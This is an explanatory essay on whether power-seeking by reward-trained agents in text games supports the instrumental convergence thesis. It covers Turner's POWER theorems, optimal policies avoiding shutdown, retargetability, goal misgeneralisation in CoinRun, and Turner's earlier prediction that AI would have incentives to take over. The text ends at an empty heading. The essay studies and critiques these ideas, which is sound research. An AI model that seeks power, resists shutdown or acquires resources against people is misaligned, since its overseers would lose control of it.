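# Does power-seeking by reward-trained agents in text games support instrumental convergence?

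## Power as a means to a goal and power as the goal

In artificial intelligence research, power-seeking is behaviour through which an agent gains money, influence, physical force or some other means of changing the world around it. Researchers look for it in settings such as text adventure games, where a program reads a passage of story, picks one of the available actions and collects points. Programs that have learned to score well in such games often finish with more power than programs that pick actions at random. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one agent for each of ten games, rewarding it only for points. The games come from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text games in which each scene is labelled for, among other things, how much power an agent gains there. The researchers set a random agent's power score to 100, and the trained agents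 averaged 163.67. The trained agents averaged 150.93 on money alone and 167.29 on social influence.

These numbers seem to fit the argument for instrumental convergence, which holds that agents of nearly every kind will seek money and influence because these will probably help with whatever goal an agent has. But the same numbers would turn up if the games awarded points for getting rich. They could also turn up if the trained agents stayed alive longer than the random ones and so passed through more scenes that count as gaining power.

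### How points shape an agent

Zork1, one of the earliest text adventures, belongs to a different collection of games, called Jericho, but its opening is easy to follow move by move. The player starts in a field west of a white house. *Comprehensible Context-driven Text Game Playing* (Yin and May, 2019) includes a transcript in which the player walks north twice, climbs a tree and takes an egg, and the fourth move raises the score from 0 to 5. The reward is the number an agent receives after each step, here the change in score, so the rewards for these four moves are 0, 0, 0 and 5. A policy is a rule that fixes which action the agent takes in each state, such as climbing when it is at the foot of the tree.

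Researchers usually write a task like this as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an MDP by five elements: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each such transition, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. The discount rate settles how much a delayed point counts. Each step of waiting multiplies a reward by γ, so the quantity that training tries to make large is

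r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the first move, r₂ for the second, and so on. From the field, the egg is therefore worth γ³ × 5. With γ at 0.9 that comes to about 3.65 points, and with γ at 0.5 to about 0.63. With γ at 0 it comes to nothing, and an agent standing in the field has no reason to prefer the tree to the mailbox.

The agent learns by trial and error, without a map of the game. In *Interactive Fiction Games*, Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2019) trained agents this way on the Jericho games. The highest-scoring agent used the deep reinforcement relevance network (DRRN), a 2016 design that Mujtaba and colleagues later modified for MACHIAVELLI. The network estimates the discounted future points for each action available in the current state. After each move, training shifts the estimate for the chosen action towards the reward received plus γ times the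 highest estimate in the new state.

At first the agent reaches the egg by luck, and its estimate for taking the egg moves towards 5. On later visits the estimate for climbing the tree moves towards 4.5 (with γ at 0.9), because climbing leads to a state worth 5. Then the estimate for the second step north moves towards 4.05, and the estimate for the first towards 3.65. The points gradually raise the estimates for the actions that led to them, and after enough playthroughs the agent heads for the tree.

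A policy is optimal when no other policy has a higher expected total of discounted reward, and all of these agents fall far short of that standard. Hausknecht and colleagues' DRRN agents averaged 32.6 of Zork1's 350 points, while an agent typing random commands averaged zero. Mujtaba and colleagues' agents earned about 30% of the available points in their ten games, compared with 12% for random choice.

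### Final and instrumental goals

The player earns reward as soon as they take the egg. Zork1's lantern, which is not a treasure, is useful because it lets the player reach treasures. As *How To Avoid Being Eaten By a Grue* (2020) explains, the cellar under the house is dark, and a player who explores it without light is immediately eaten by a monster called a grue. *STARLING* (2024) adds that an agent that enters the troll room without both the lantern and the sword fails and receives negative reward.

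Philosophers would call collecting treasure the final goal here and getting the lantern an instrumental one. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) follows the usage in which a final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is one the agent pursues because it helps with something else.

The distinction is clear enough for a person playing Zork1 but less clear for a trained network. A DRRN agent that has learned the game well will have high estimates for taking the egg and for taking the lantern. Each estimate is a single number that combines the points due now with the points expected later, so it doesn't show that the lantern is a means. For an agent like this, "final" and "instrumental" describe where the points come from, and an observer who sees only that the agent picks things up cannot tell which word applies.

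Training can also produce an agent that pursues a means without pursuing the end it served. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, recounts an experiment in which an agent learned to open chests with keys. In new environments full of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. An observer could easily have described the agent as collecting keys for their own sake, though keys had mattered in training only because they opened chests.

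### The instrumental convergence thesis

The argument that power serves almost any goal owes much to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007; published 2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have drives to protect themselves and acquire resources, among other drives. By "drive" he meant a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it.

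Omohundro's usual example is a chess robot. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes one whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and it could use money to buy chess books and tutors. It therefore has a reason to acquire both, even by breaking into computers or robbing banks if nothing in its goal counts against that. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a ten-minute presentation of the paper, Omohundro makes the same point about space, time, matter and free energy, arguing that having more of them helps with almost all goals.

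Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, states the argument for instrumental convergence as a conditional: if a robot's goal is to play good chess, and more resources help it play better chess, then it should try to get more resources. The conclusion holds only if resources help with the goal. Omohundro allows that some odd goals, such as turning oneself off, fall outside the argument, but he thinks they do not matter for most real systems. In a text game, whether resources help needs checking case by case. Gold, for example, helps a player only if the story later lets them spend it on something that leads to points.

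The philosopher Nick Bostrom named instrumental convergence and gave it its standard wording. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that several instrumental values make an agent more likely to succeed "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and infers that they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His candidates include self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He does not list power itself. Tarsney points out that power plays little explicit role in either Omohundro or Bostrom, and that later writers used it as an umbrella term, since staying alive and having resources both give an agent the ability to get things done.

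Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. Nobody would say that people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, he wrote, though doing so serves many human goals. He also attached conditions that bear on small game-playing agents. Gathering resources takes effort, which may not be worthwhile for an agent without the technology to turn raw resources into something useful. An agent also has to recognise that something would be useful, and Bostrom thought more intelligent agents were more likely to do so. This is why he concentrated on a hypothetical superintelligence.

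A DRRN agent recognises very little and learns by repetition. Mujtaba and colleagues trained theirs for 50,000 steps on each game. If such an agent learns to pick up money because money leads to points, it has acquired through training a behaviour that Bostrom's account attributes to foresight. That would still be instrumental behaviour of a sort, and arguably interesting, because it would mean that the tendency can appear in systems that do no deliberate planning. But it would be weaker evidence about how a capable planner would behave.

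### Being useful and being pursued

Thorstad divides the inference in Bostrom's sentence into a premise and a conclusion. The premise, which he calls Goal Realization, is that several values would increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. From this Bostrom concludes that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those values, a claim Thorstad calls Goal Pursuit.

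Goal Realization can be true while Goal Pursuit is false. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. Agents have several goals at once, and pursuing something useful for one may do too much harm to the others. He also notes, without pressing the point, that many arguments from usefulness to pursuit assume that artificial agents have goals and optimise for them, which may not describe a given system well. He is arguing against a stronger claim than either, that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and scores in text games do not come close to testing that claim.

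Separating Goal Realization from Goal Pursuit is helpful for the games because each requires different evidence. Goal Realization depends largely on the game, so someone with the full script could work out, without training an agent, whether money opens routes to many different endings. (Alexander Turner and colleagues' measure POWER does something similar for Markov decision processes in general. It measures how well an optimal agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions.) Goal Pursuit is a claim about agents, so testing it requires training them and observing their behavior.

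The score of 163.67 seems to be evidence for Goal Pursuit because it reflects what agents did, but it doesn't show why they did it. The thesis is about agents pursuing something because it is useful for many goals. Thorstad's bank-robbery worry has less force here than usual, since an agent rewarded only for points has not been trained to have scruples that could outweigh the money.

### Three explanations of the same score

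If a trained agent in some version of Zork1 ends up with more possessions than a random agent, it may have taken them as means to points. For example, it takes the lantern because its value estimates for everything beyond the dark cellar have propagated back to that action. If the game's author moved the points from one underground treasure to another, a newly trained agent would still take the lantern. The convergence thesis predicts this behaviour, within limits. The lantern is useless to a player whose only goal is the egg in the tree, so how convergent taking it is depends on which goals one considers, and a single game with a single scoring rule cannot settle that.

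A game might also reward gaining power directly. For example, it might give the player five points for taking a jewelled golden egg, which also makes the player richer. An agent trained on score would take the egg even if wealth had no further use in the story. If the five points were given for opening a mailbox instead, a newly trained agent would have no reason to climb the tree where the egg is, unless the egg had some other use. Taking the egg for points confirms that training on reward works, but it doesn't support the idea that power is useful for most goals, because the agent is rewarded for gaining power itself.

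The possessions might also be a by-product of how the agent plays or of how researchers count. Hausknecht and colleagues' random agent chooses from eleven commands, including "take all", so in the right room it can pick up the lantern and the sword without having learned anything. Counting can have a similar effect. Mujtaba and colleagues add up the power labels for each scene over a whole playthrough. In Zork1, that method would count few scenes for an agent killed early and many for one that survives. If scenes on average carry some gain in power, the survivor would get the higher total even if its choices within each scene were no more power-seeking than random ones.

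More than one of these explanations can be true of the same game, and even of the same move. Zork1 awards points for treasures and, according to *How To Avoid Being Eaten By a Grue*, for passing milestones that a player needs in order to explore further, so a single move can both earn points and open up the rest of the map. To find out how much of the agent's behaviour is due to the points, researchers would need to train a second agent on a copy of the game in which the milestone earns none.

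## What is proved about optimal policies

Bostrom's premise, that some things help with a wide range of final goals, can become a theorem once someone defines "goal", "help" and "a wide range" exactly. Turner, Smith and colleagues did this for Markov decision processes in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021). They represent a goal as a reward function, which gives every state a number, and study agents that follow optimal policies. They prove that in environments with a certain kind of symmetry, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which often means not dying or shutting down. "Most" has a technical meaning here that is easy to misread, and the theorems' implications for text games depend on it.

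### What an agent can do from a state

The paper's running example is a small environment with no rewards yet. The agent begins at a state with three exits. One leads to a dead end, which the agent can't leave. The left exit leads to a pair of states, here called L1 and L2, and the right exit leads to another pair, R1 and R2. At L1 the agent can stay or move to L2, but from L2 it can only return to L1. On the right, it can stay at either state or move to the other.

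Turner and colleagues describe an agent's options through visit distributions. For a given policy and starting state, the visit distribution lists the expected number of visits to each state, counting a visit t steps from now as γᵗ of a visit. An agent at the dead end has only one visit distribution, because every policy keeps it there. It visits the dead end 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) times, or 10 times when γ is 0.9. An agent at L1 has two possible visit distributions, and an agent at R1 has three.

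| Starting state | What the agent does | Discounted visits when γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Dead end | Stays | Dead end 10 |
| L1 | Stays | L1 10 |
| L1 | Alternates | L1 5.26, L2 4.74 |
| R1 | Stays | R1 10 |
| R1 | Alternates | R1 5.26, R2 4.74 |
| R1 | Moves to R2 and stays | R1 1, R2 9 |

A policy's value under a reward function is the sum, over all states, of the state's visits times its reward. If the reward is 0.2 at R1 and 0.8 at R2, then from R1 the value of staying is 2, the value of alternating between the two states is about 4.84, and the value of moving to R2 for good is 7.4. The optimal value of a state, V*, is the highest value any policy achieves from it, so V* at R1 is 7.4. Alternating is never strictly the best choice, whatever the two rewards are, so it can be left out of the proofs.

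### The POWER formula

Turner and colleagues start from a common view in philosophy that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Optimal value measures how well an agent could do at one goal, so averaging it over many reward functions gives a rough measure of power, which they then correct in two ways.

V* includes the reward for the starting state, which the agent collects whatever it does, so they subtract it. The total also grows without limit as γ approaches 1: the visits add up to 10 when γ is 0.9, to 100 when it is 0.99, and to 1,000 when it is 0.999. With the starting visit gone, the remaining visits add up to γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the inverse of that figure brings them back to a total of 1. The measure is therefore

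POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where s is the state and V* is its optimal value under R. The result is on the same scale as the rewards. In the example above, the single reward function contributes (0.1/0.9) × (7.4 − 0.2) = 0.8, which is the reward the agent can collect at R2 on every step after the first.

Now suppose that each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. An agent at the dead end receives the same reward r forever. Its optimal value is r/(1 − γ), subtracting r leaves rγ/(1 − γ), and rescaling gives r. The average of r is 1/2, so the dead end has a POWER of 1/2. An agent at R1 can settle in whichever of the two states has the higher reward, so R1's POWER is the average of the larger of two draws. The larger draw is below x only if both are, which has probability x². Its average is therefore the integral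 of 1 − x² from 0 to 1, which is 2/3.

L1's POWER falls in between, at (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9, because an agent there that prefers L2 can be in it only every other step. Each extra option adds less POWER than the one before. With n states to settle in, the best draw averages n/(n + 1), so a third option raises POWER from 2/3 to 3/4 and a tenth barely changes it.

An action is more POWER-seeking than another available action if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. This definition does not depend on what the agent is trying to do.

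POWER also differs from the everyday idea of acquiring useful things. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step, in both directions and with certainty, then the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a Zork1 player standing next to the lantern can pick it up or drop it in one move, and dropping it restores the earlier state exactly. With γ at 0.99, holding the lantern then gives at most 0.01 more POWER than leaving it on the floor. The player loses a lot of POWER by walking into the dark cellar without it. POWER therefore changes mostly when an agent does something it cannot undo, whereas a count of acquisitions would rise each time the player picked something up.

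### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

POWER depends on which reward functions are averaged. If the only one gives reward just at the dead end, the dead end has as much POWER as any state can have. The ranking of 1/2 below 2/3 might therefore result only from drawing rewards uniformly from 0 to 1. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each reward function with versions that rearrange its rewards among the states.

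The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions obtained by reassigning the same rewards to different states. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with a simplified version of Pac-Man that has three outcomes. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can finish with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose that death is worth 10, one fruit 5 and the other 0. There are six ways to assign these rewards to the outcomes. Going left is optimal in the two that assign 10 to death, and going right is optimal in the four that assign 10 to a fruit.

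"Most" is a statement about counts like this one. A state s has more POWER than a state s′ for most reward functions if, in every orbit, the members that favour s are at least as numerous as the members that favour s′. Members for which the two states tie count for neither side. (The formal definition covers probability distributions over reward functions too, and a single reward function is the special case of a distribution with all its weight in one place.)

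This definition of "most" is weaker than the ordinary one in that an even split satisfies it, but stronger in that it has to hold in every orbit. It therefore also holds within any family of rewards that contains every rearrangement of its members. But the definition counts every member of an orbit equally, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some members than others. A game designer choosing where to put 350 points, for example, would favor some placements over others.

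### The permutation argument

The proof that R1 beats L1 in this sense begins by swapping L1 with R1 and L2 with R2. An agent at L1 can stay there or alternate between L1 and L2. The swap turns these options into staying at R1 and alternating between R1 and R2, both of which are available to an agent at R1. In the paper's terms, the options at R1 contain a copy of the options at L1. They also include moving to R2 for good, which has no counterpart at L1.

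Take any reward function that makes L1 more valuable than R1, and swap the rewards in the same way. For instance, let L1 and L2 pay 1 and all other states pay 0. With γ at 0.9, L1 is worth 10 and R1 is worth 0, and after the swap the figures change places. The general case follows from a chain of three comparisons:

V*(R1), swapped ≥ V*(L1), original > V*(R1), original ≥ V*(L1), swapped

The first comparison holds because an agent at R1 can copy whatever the agent at L1 was doing and collect the same rewards. The second is the starting assumption. The third is the first with the original and swapped rewards exchanged, since swapping twice restores the original rewards. So every reward function that favours L1 has a partner in its orbit that favours R1, and no two share a partner, which means that those favouring L1 can never be a majority of the orbit.

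The argument doesn't work in reverse, because an agent on the right has the extra option of staying in R2, while an agent on the left has to keep leaving L2. Suppose R2 gives a reward of 1, L2 gives 0.6 and everything else gives 0. Starting at R1 is then worth 9 and starting at L1 about 2.84. If the rewards of R2 and L2 are swapped, starting at R1 is still worth more, at 5.4 compared with 4.74 for L1. Because of cases like this, more reward assignments favour R1 than L1.

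Proposition 6.6 applies the same reasoning to POWER. If the options at one state contain a copy of the options at another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most distributions over reward functions. If every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, rearranging the states leaves the distribution over reward functions unchanged, so its orbit has only one member. The inequality then holds for that distribution, as it did for 0.59 and 0.67.

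### Keeping options open

Proposition 6.9 compares actions rather than states. Suppose an agent in state s can choose between actions a and a′, and the options available after a include a copy of those available after a′. If the agent cannot return to s after taking a′, then a leads to at least as much POWER as a′ for most reward functions. If the agent can get from s to the states beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those two actions, then a is optimal at least as often as a′, again in the orbit-by-orbit sense. Both conclusions hold at every discount rate. In the example, a is going right and a′ is going left.

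When γ is 0, the advantage can disappear, because options have instrumental value only for an agent that cares about later rewards. An agent that cares only about the next state goes wherever the next reward is higher, so if the rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, left and right are equally likely to be optimal. The definition of "most" allows for this tie.

The proposition requires a close match between the two sides, which real tasks often lack. Turner and colleagues say only that it "suggests" that a robot crossing a room will tend not to smash a vase immediately, because it would then have strictly fewer options. Their next theorem requires less symmetry but applies only to agents that maximise average reward.

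### Avoiding terminal states

As γ approaches 1, the first few steps matter less and less compared with later ones. In the limit, an agent maximises its average reward per step, so only its long-run behaviour counts. From the start of the example, it can end up at the dead end, L1, R1 or R2, or it can alternate within either pair. Each of these outcomes gives a recurrent state distribution, which is the fraction of time the agent spends in each state in the long run.

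Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of such patterns. If the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, and no other worthwhile pattern shares a state with either set, then for most reward functions an average-optimal policy is at least as likely to end up in the larger set as in the smaller one. Unlike Proposition 6.9, the theorem does not depend on how the agent gets there, so the routes can differ in length and pass through different states.

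Corollary 6.14 applies this to any single state in which an agent could remain forever. If there is another such state, average-optimal policies tend to end up somewhere other than the first, and if there is a third, the tendency is strict. They can still enter the state and leave it, as when a robot crosses the middle of a room where it could have idled forever. But an agent can never leave a terminal state, so a policy that tends not to end up in one must tend not to enter it. Designers often represent shutdown or destruction as a terminal state, so Turner and colleagues conclude that average-optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown.

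The 2021 paper guarantees the tendency for at least half of each orbit and leaves open whether more symmetry would guarantee a larger share. Turner and Tadepalli prove that it does. In the example, an agent that avoids the dead end can settle at L1, R1 or R2. If a reward function makes the dead end the best place to finish, swapping the dead end's reward with that of each alternative in turn yields three different reward functions that favour finishing elsewhere. Avoiding the dead end is therefore optimal for at least three-quarters of every orbit. With n alternatives, the share is at least n/(n + 1).

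A text game with many endings fits this result quite well if each ending is treated as a terminal state whose reward is the final score. Suppose one early choice kills the player at once, while another leaves 20 other endings within reach. Then for at least 20 out of every 21 ways of assigning a given set of 21 scores to the 21 endings, an optimal player can choose to stay alive. Keeping the 20 endings open counts as seeking POWER even if the character never gains money or friends.

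Average reward per step is a poor fit for games that award points during play. Zork1's 350 points average out to zero per step over an endless future, however well the agent plays. Every policy is therefore average-optimal, so the theorem is true but uninformative about how to play.

### Pac-Man without the score

Turner and colleagues use the full game of Pac-Man to show how broadly the corollary applies. They keep the maze, the ghosts and the rules of movement, but instead of the usual score they consider every way of assigning numbers to the game's states. One reward function might give a reward only when Pac-Man stands in a particular corner with two ghosts above him. Turner and Tadepalli note that typical reward functions of this kind would look like random noise to a human.

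A ghost is immediately to Pac-Man's left. If he goes left, he dies, and the game stays forever on a "game over" screen showing the final position. If he goes another way, he can reach thousands of long-run patterns. By Corollary 6.14, average-optimal policies tend not to go left. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes immediate death optimal.

Many of those alternatives are also deaths, because each "game over" screen shows a different final position and so counts as a different terminal state. A policy may avoid the nearby ghost because dying later in another position gives a higher reward. Such a policy keeps its options open only until it reaches that position.

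In this example, the rules of the game stay fixed while the rewards vary, and the result is a count over those rewards. It doesn't show whether a particular reward function favours going left or right, so finding out what the real Pac-Man score favours requires examining that score. Suppose a designer awards 1,000 points for the "game over" screen just to the left and nothing for anything else. Most rearrangements of that reward function favour going right, as the corollary requires, but the optimal policy for the designer's own version is to go left into the ghost.

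Mujtaba and colleagues' agents each learned from the one scoring rule that came with the game. In the theorems' terms, that rule is one member of one orbit, and a person chose it with a story in mind. The theorems would be true whether all ten rules rewarded wealth and influence, which would lead the agents to score high on power, or punished them, which would presumably lead the agents to score low. The average of 163.67 therefore can't confirm the theorems or count against them.

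Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers don't pick reward functions at random and usually try to specify a good one, but they write that it may be hard to find a member of the orbit that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking. This worry is reasonable, but it concerns how people write rewards, which the theorems do not address.

### Where the proofs stop

The theorems cover finite Markov decision processes in which the agent always knows the exact state. A text adventure has finitely many states if its counters have limits, but the player sees only a passage of text and has to guess the rest of the state. Chance can also break the symmetry, since an exact copy requires matching probabilities on both sides. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold for partly observed tasks and for approximate symmetries, but leave both to later work.

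Tarsney objects to how theorems of this kind represent goals. They assume that an agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards, one for each moment. He thinks results that rest on assumptions this specific can give only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of goals and situations. A goal such as visiting three places in a particular order fits this format only if the state records where the agent has been.

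Optimality is the assumption that fits the games least, since trained agents earned about 30% of the available points. It affects the POWER measure as well as the predictions. Turner and colleagues note that a person would pick the winning lottery ticket under some policy, so that person's POWER includes the ability to win the lottery. They construct a more extreme case in which the agent has 10^(10^10) actions. At one state, half the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. At a second state, one action leads to a third outcome, another leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth.

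The second state has more POWER because it can lead to three outcomes, but an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find two of them, so the first state is more useful to that agent. Turner and colleagues sketch a version of POWER based on the policies an agent would actually find. Under this version, an agent gains power by learning more about its environment. An agent that learns by trial and error would face the same difficulty in a text game where a long and exact series of commands unlocks the best ending. Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with a broader condition, retargetability, which some trained agents may meet.

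An optimal agent may not go to the state with the most POWER. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the agent can go north, to a state with three long-run options, or north-east, to a state with two of the same three. When rewards are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and γ is 1, the north state has a POWER of 3/4 and the north-east state has a POWER of 2/3. Yet going north is optimal with probability 1/3, because it is worthwhile only if the best of the three options is the one missing from the north-east. Otherwise north is a detour, so going north-east is optimal with probability 2/3.

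POWER measures how well an agent could do on average, while the probability of being optimal measures how often an action is the best one, and the two can rank choices differently. Thorstad introduces one of the results by saying that states with more options tend to be optimal because they have more power. A safer claim is that, under certain conditions, having more options increases both POWER and the probability of being optimal.

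Accumulating resources is the form of power-seeking closest to what the MACHIAVELLI agents did. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies will tend to gather resources to the detriment of any other agents in the environment. They say they do not yet formally understand if, when or why seeking POWER disempowers others, and they caution that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents would seek power.

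In the introduction to his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) made the bolder prediction that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. A year later, he added a note to his original post on the theorems, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He had come to think the post gave an unrealistic picture of what reward does in training.

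An older theorem deals with resources directly. Tarsney describes a 2016 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which an agent distributes resources among separate regions of its world, and fixed rules determine how resources used at one step produce new ones at the next. The model assumes that resources are useful, which a proof of the conjecture would have to derive.

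## What is proved about trained agents

An agent that earns about 30% of a game's points is far from optimal, so theorems about optimal policies don't directly apply to it. Turner and Tadepalli show that much of the argument behind those theorems holds without optimality. It only requires the decision process to be retargetable, meaning that permuting its inputs, such as the rewards for different outcomes, can change what it chooses.

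### Choosing badly and still surviving

In the simplified Pac-Man example, an agent that always takes the best outcome goes left to its death under two of the six ways of assigning 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes, and goes right to the cherry or the apple under the other four. Turner and Tadepalli applied other decision rules to the same assignments. One rule always takes the worst outcome. A "Boltzmann-rational" rule picks each outcome with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its utility, so it usually takes the best one but occasionally takes another. A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3.

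| Utility of death, cherry, apple | Best outcome: chance of survival | Worst outcome: chance of survival | Boltzmann: chance of survival | Satisficer: chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 0% | 100% | 0.7% | 50% |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0% | 100% | 0.7% | 50% |
| 5, 10, 0 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 5, 0, 10 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 0, 10, 5 | 100% | 0% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 0, 5, 10 | 100% | 0% | over 99.9% | 100% |

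Even the agent that takes the worst outcome survives under four of the six assignments, though not the same four as the agent that takes the best. The satisficer favours survival under two assignments and is evenly split under the other four. None of these rules favours death more often than survival, because the agent stays alive in two of the three outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version of this result for any rule whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the options. They give the example of a rule that always goes left, whatever the utilities, as one that is not retargetable.

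Choosing at random is also retargetable, though trivially. An agent that picks each of the three outcomes with equal probability survives two times in three under every assignment, so no assignment makes death more likely than survival. The power scores in the text games compare trained agents with a random one. Both can satisfy the theorem, so the theorem gives no reason to expect their scores to differ.

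A random player in a text game is a slightly different case, because it picks a random action in each scene rather than a random ending. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to turning a steering wheel at random instead of driving to a random destination. Such a player may well die early, but how early depends on the game.

### Counting the permutations

The general result concerns two sets of outcomes, A and B. In the example, A contains only death and B contains the two fruits. A decision process takes an input, here the list of utilities, and gives a probability of ending up in each set. It is n-retargetable from A to B if each orbit has n permutations that meet three conditions for every input favouring A:

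- Each permutation turns the input into one that favours B.
- The permuted input is still among the inputs under consideration.
- Different permutations never produce the same input, even when they start from different ones.

Pac-Man has two suitable permutations, which swap the utility of death with that of the cherry or that of the apple. With utilities listed in the order death, cherry, apple, they turn 10, 5, 0 into 5, 10, 0 and 0, 5, 10, and they turn 10, 0, 5 into 0, 10, 5 and 5, 0, 10. The four resulting assignments are all different and all favour survival, so an agent that takes the best outcome is 2-retargetable from death to fruit.

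Theorem 3.6 states that if a process is n-retargetable from A to B, then in every orbit

number of inputs favouring B ≥ n × number of inputs favouring A

The proof works by counting inputs. Permutations turn each input that favours A into n inputs that favour B, and they never produce the same one twice.

The result depends on which assignments are considered. If the only possible ones were (10, 5, 0) and (5, 10, 0), swapping death with the apple would produce an assignment that isn't on the list, so n would fall to 1 and the guarantee would be an even split.

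### Leaving the first room

Turner and Tadepalli apply the theorem to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari adventure game in which the player avoids traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game is hard for learning algorithms because points are rare. They mainly ask whether an agent will leave the first room.

The proofs begin with a smaller case, in which an agent learns which of five opening moves to make. Each move has a fixed reward. Over 100 trials the agent mostly repeats the best move it has found, but with probability ε it tries another. The chance that it never tries the best move is at most (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰, which is about 0.6% when ε is 0.2. The agent therefore nearly always learns to choose the move with the highest reward, and the learning process is 4-retargetable from any one move to the other four.

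Being retargetable between actions does not make an agent cautious, though. Suppose the player dies unless the first move is down the ladder. An agent that learns from rewards attached to moves will choose one of the four fatal moves under most reward functions. Rewards must depend on where the player ends up for most reward functions to favour survival.

For the first room, Turner and Tadepalli therefore attach rewards to the screen the agent sees at step 1,000. They first consider an agent that can work out how to reach whichever screen has the highest reward. Far more screens require leaving the room than don't, and n is roughly the ratio of the first number to the second. They then use a simpler reward that gives each item in the final inventory a fixed value. An agent that stays can finish with the key or with nothing, while one that leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch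 or only an amulet. Swapping the key's value with each of the other three items' values gives n = 3.

Both of these agents search the game perfectly, and training may not produce similar agents. The deep Q-network (DQN), a learning algorithm from 2015, scored zero in published tests on this game. Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never picked up the first key. If so, it never received any reward for an item, and swapping the values of the key and the sword would not have changed its behaviour. DQN is therefore not retargetable away from the first room.

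An algorithm that can explore three more rooms, where there is a sword, is more retargetable. If it stays in the first room when the key is worth more than the sword, swapping the two values will make it go for the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, which explores this game well, to be more retargetable still, but they argue this informally. Their argument assumes that training discovers the alternatives and can teach the agent to reach whichever one the reward favours. They also speculate, more broadly, that more capable training methods will be more retargetable and so produce more power-seeking.

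### What reward does to a policy

Retargetability is a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a property of the policy it produces. The theorem doesn't require the policy to have reward as its goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that deep reinforcement learning agents usually won't come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. He also thinks it is usually a mistake to read a reward function as stating how good each outcome is. If a designer rewards a robot for picking up trash, the reward strengthens whatever in the network led to that behaviour, such as recognising trash and moving towards it. The robot may end up seeking trash without having any goal that concerns reward.

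Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge in a footnote that they use "reward function" loosely when they imply that it describes a trained agent's goals. They add that the problem arises especially with policy-gradient methods, which use reward to adjust a policy directly. A DRRN agent instead chooses actions by estimating future points, so reward has a more visible role in its decisions.

Even so, the estimates reflect only the points that the agent received in training. If researchers train such an agent on Zork1 until it reliably climbs the tree for the egg, then stop training and move the five points to the mailbox, the agent will still climb the tree. Retraining it would probably send it to the mailbox, and retargetability refers to this response to retraining.

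### Goals that fit the training data

If training does not necessarily produce an agent that pursues reward, a theorem about trained agents must assume something else about what they pursue. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that the agent learns a goal, which they treat as a reward function that may differ from the one used in training. They then ask which goals the agent could have learned, given how it behaves.

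The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the trained agent's chosen action has the highest expected reward in each state the agent visited during training. The reward function used in training may be one of many in the set.

Krakovna and Kramar's example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behavior fit both a goal of reaching the coin and a goal of reaching the end. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and competently ran to the end of the level, which was not the goal the designers had intended.

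CoinRun shows that a learned goal can differ from the training reward. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that all the goals in the set are equally likely, which CoinRun doesn't show. Formally, the set allows any rewards in states the agent has not visited, including every state with a moved coin. A reward function drawn at random from the set would therefore usually send the agent somewhere arbitrary, but the actual agent ran to the end of the level, as it had done many times before.

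Thorstad (2026) similarly objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that current systems learn features that carry over to new cases, so a model that has learned not to steal one kind of snake will probably not steal an unfamiliar kind either.

### The choice to shut down

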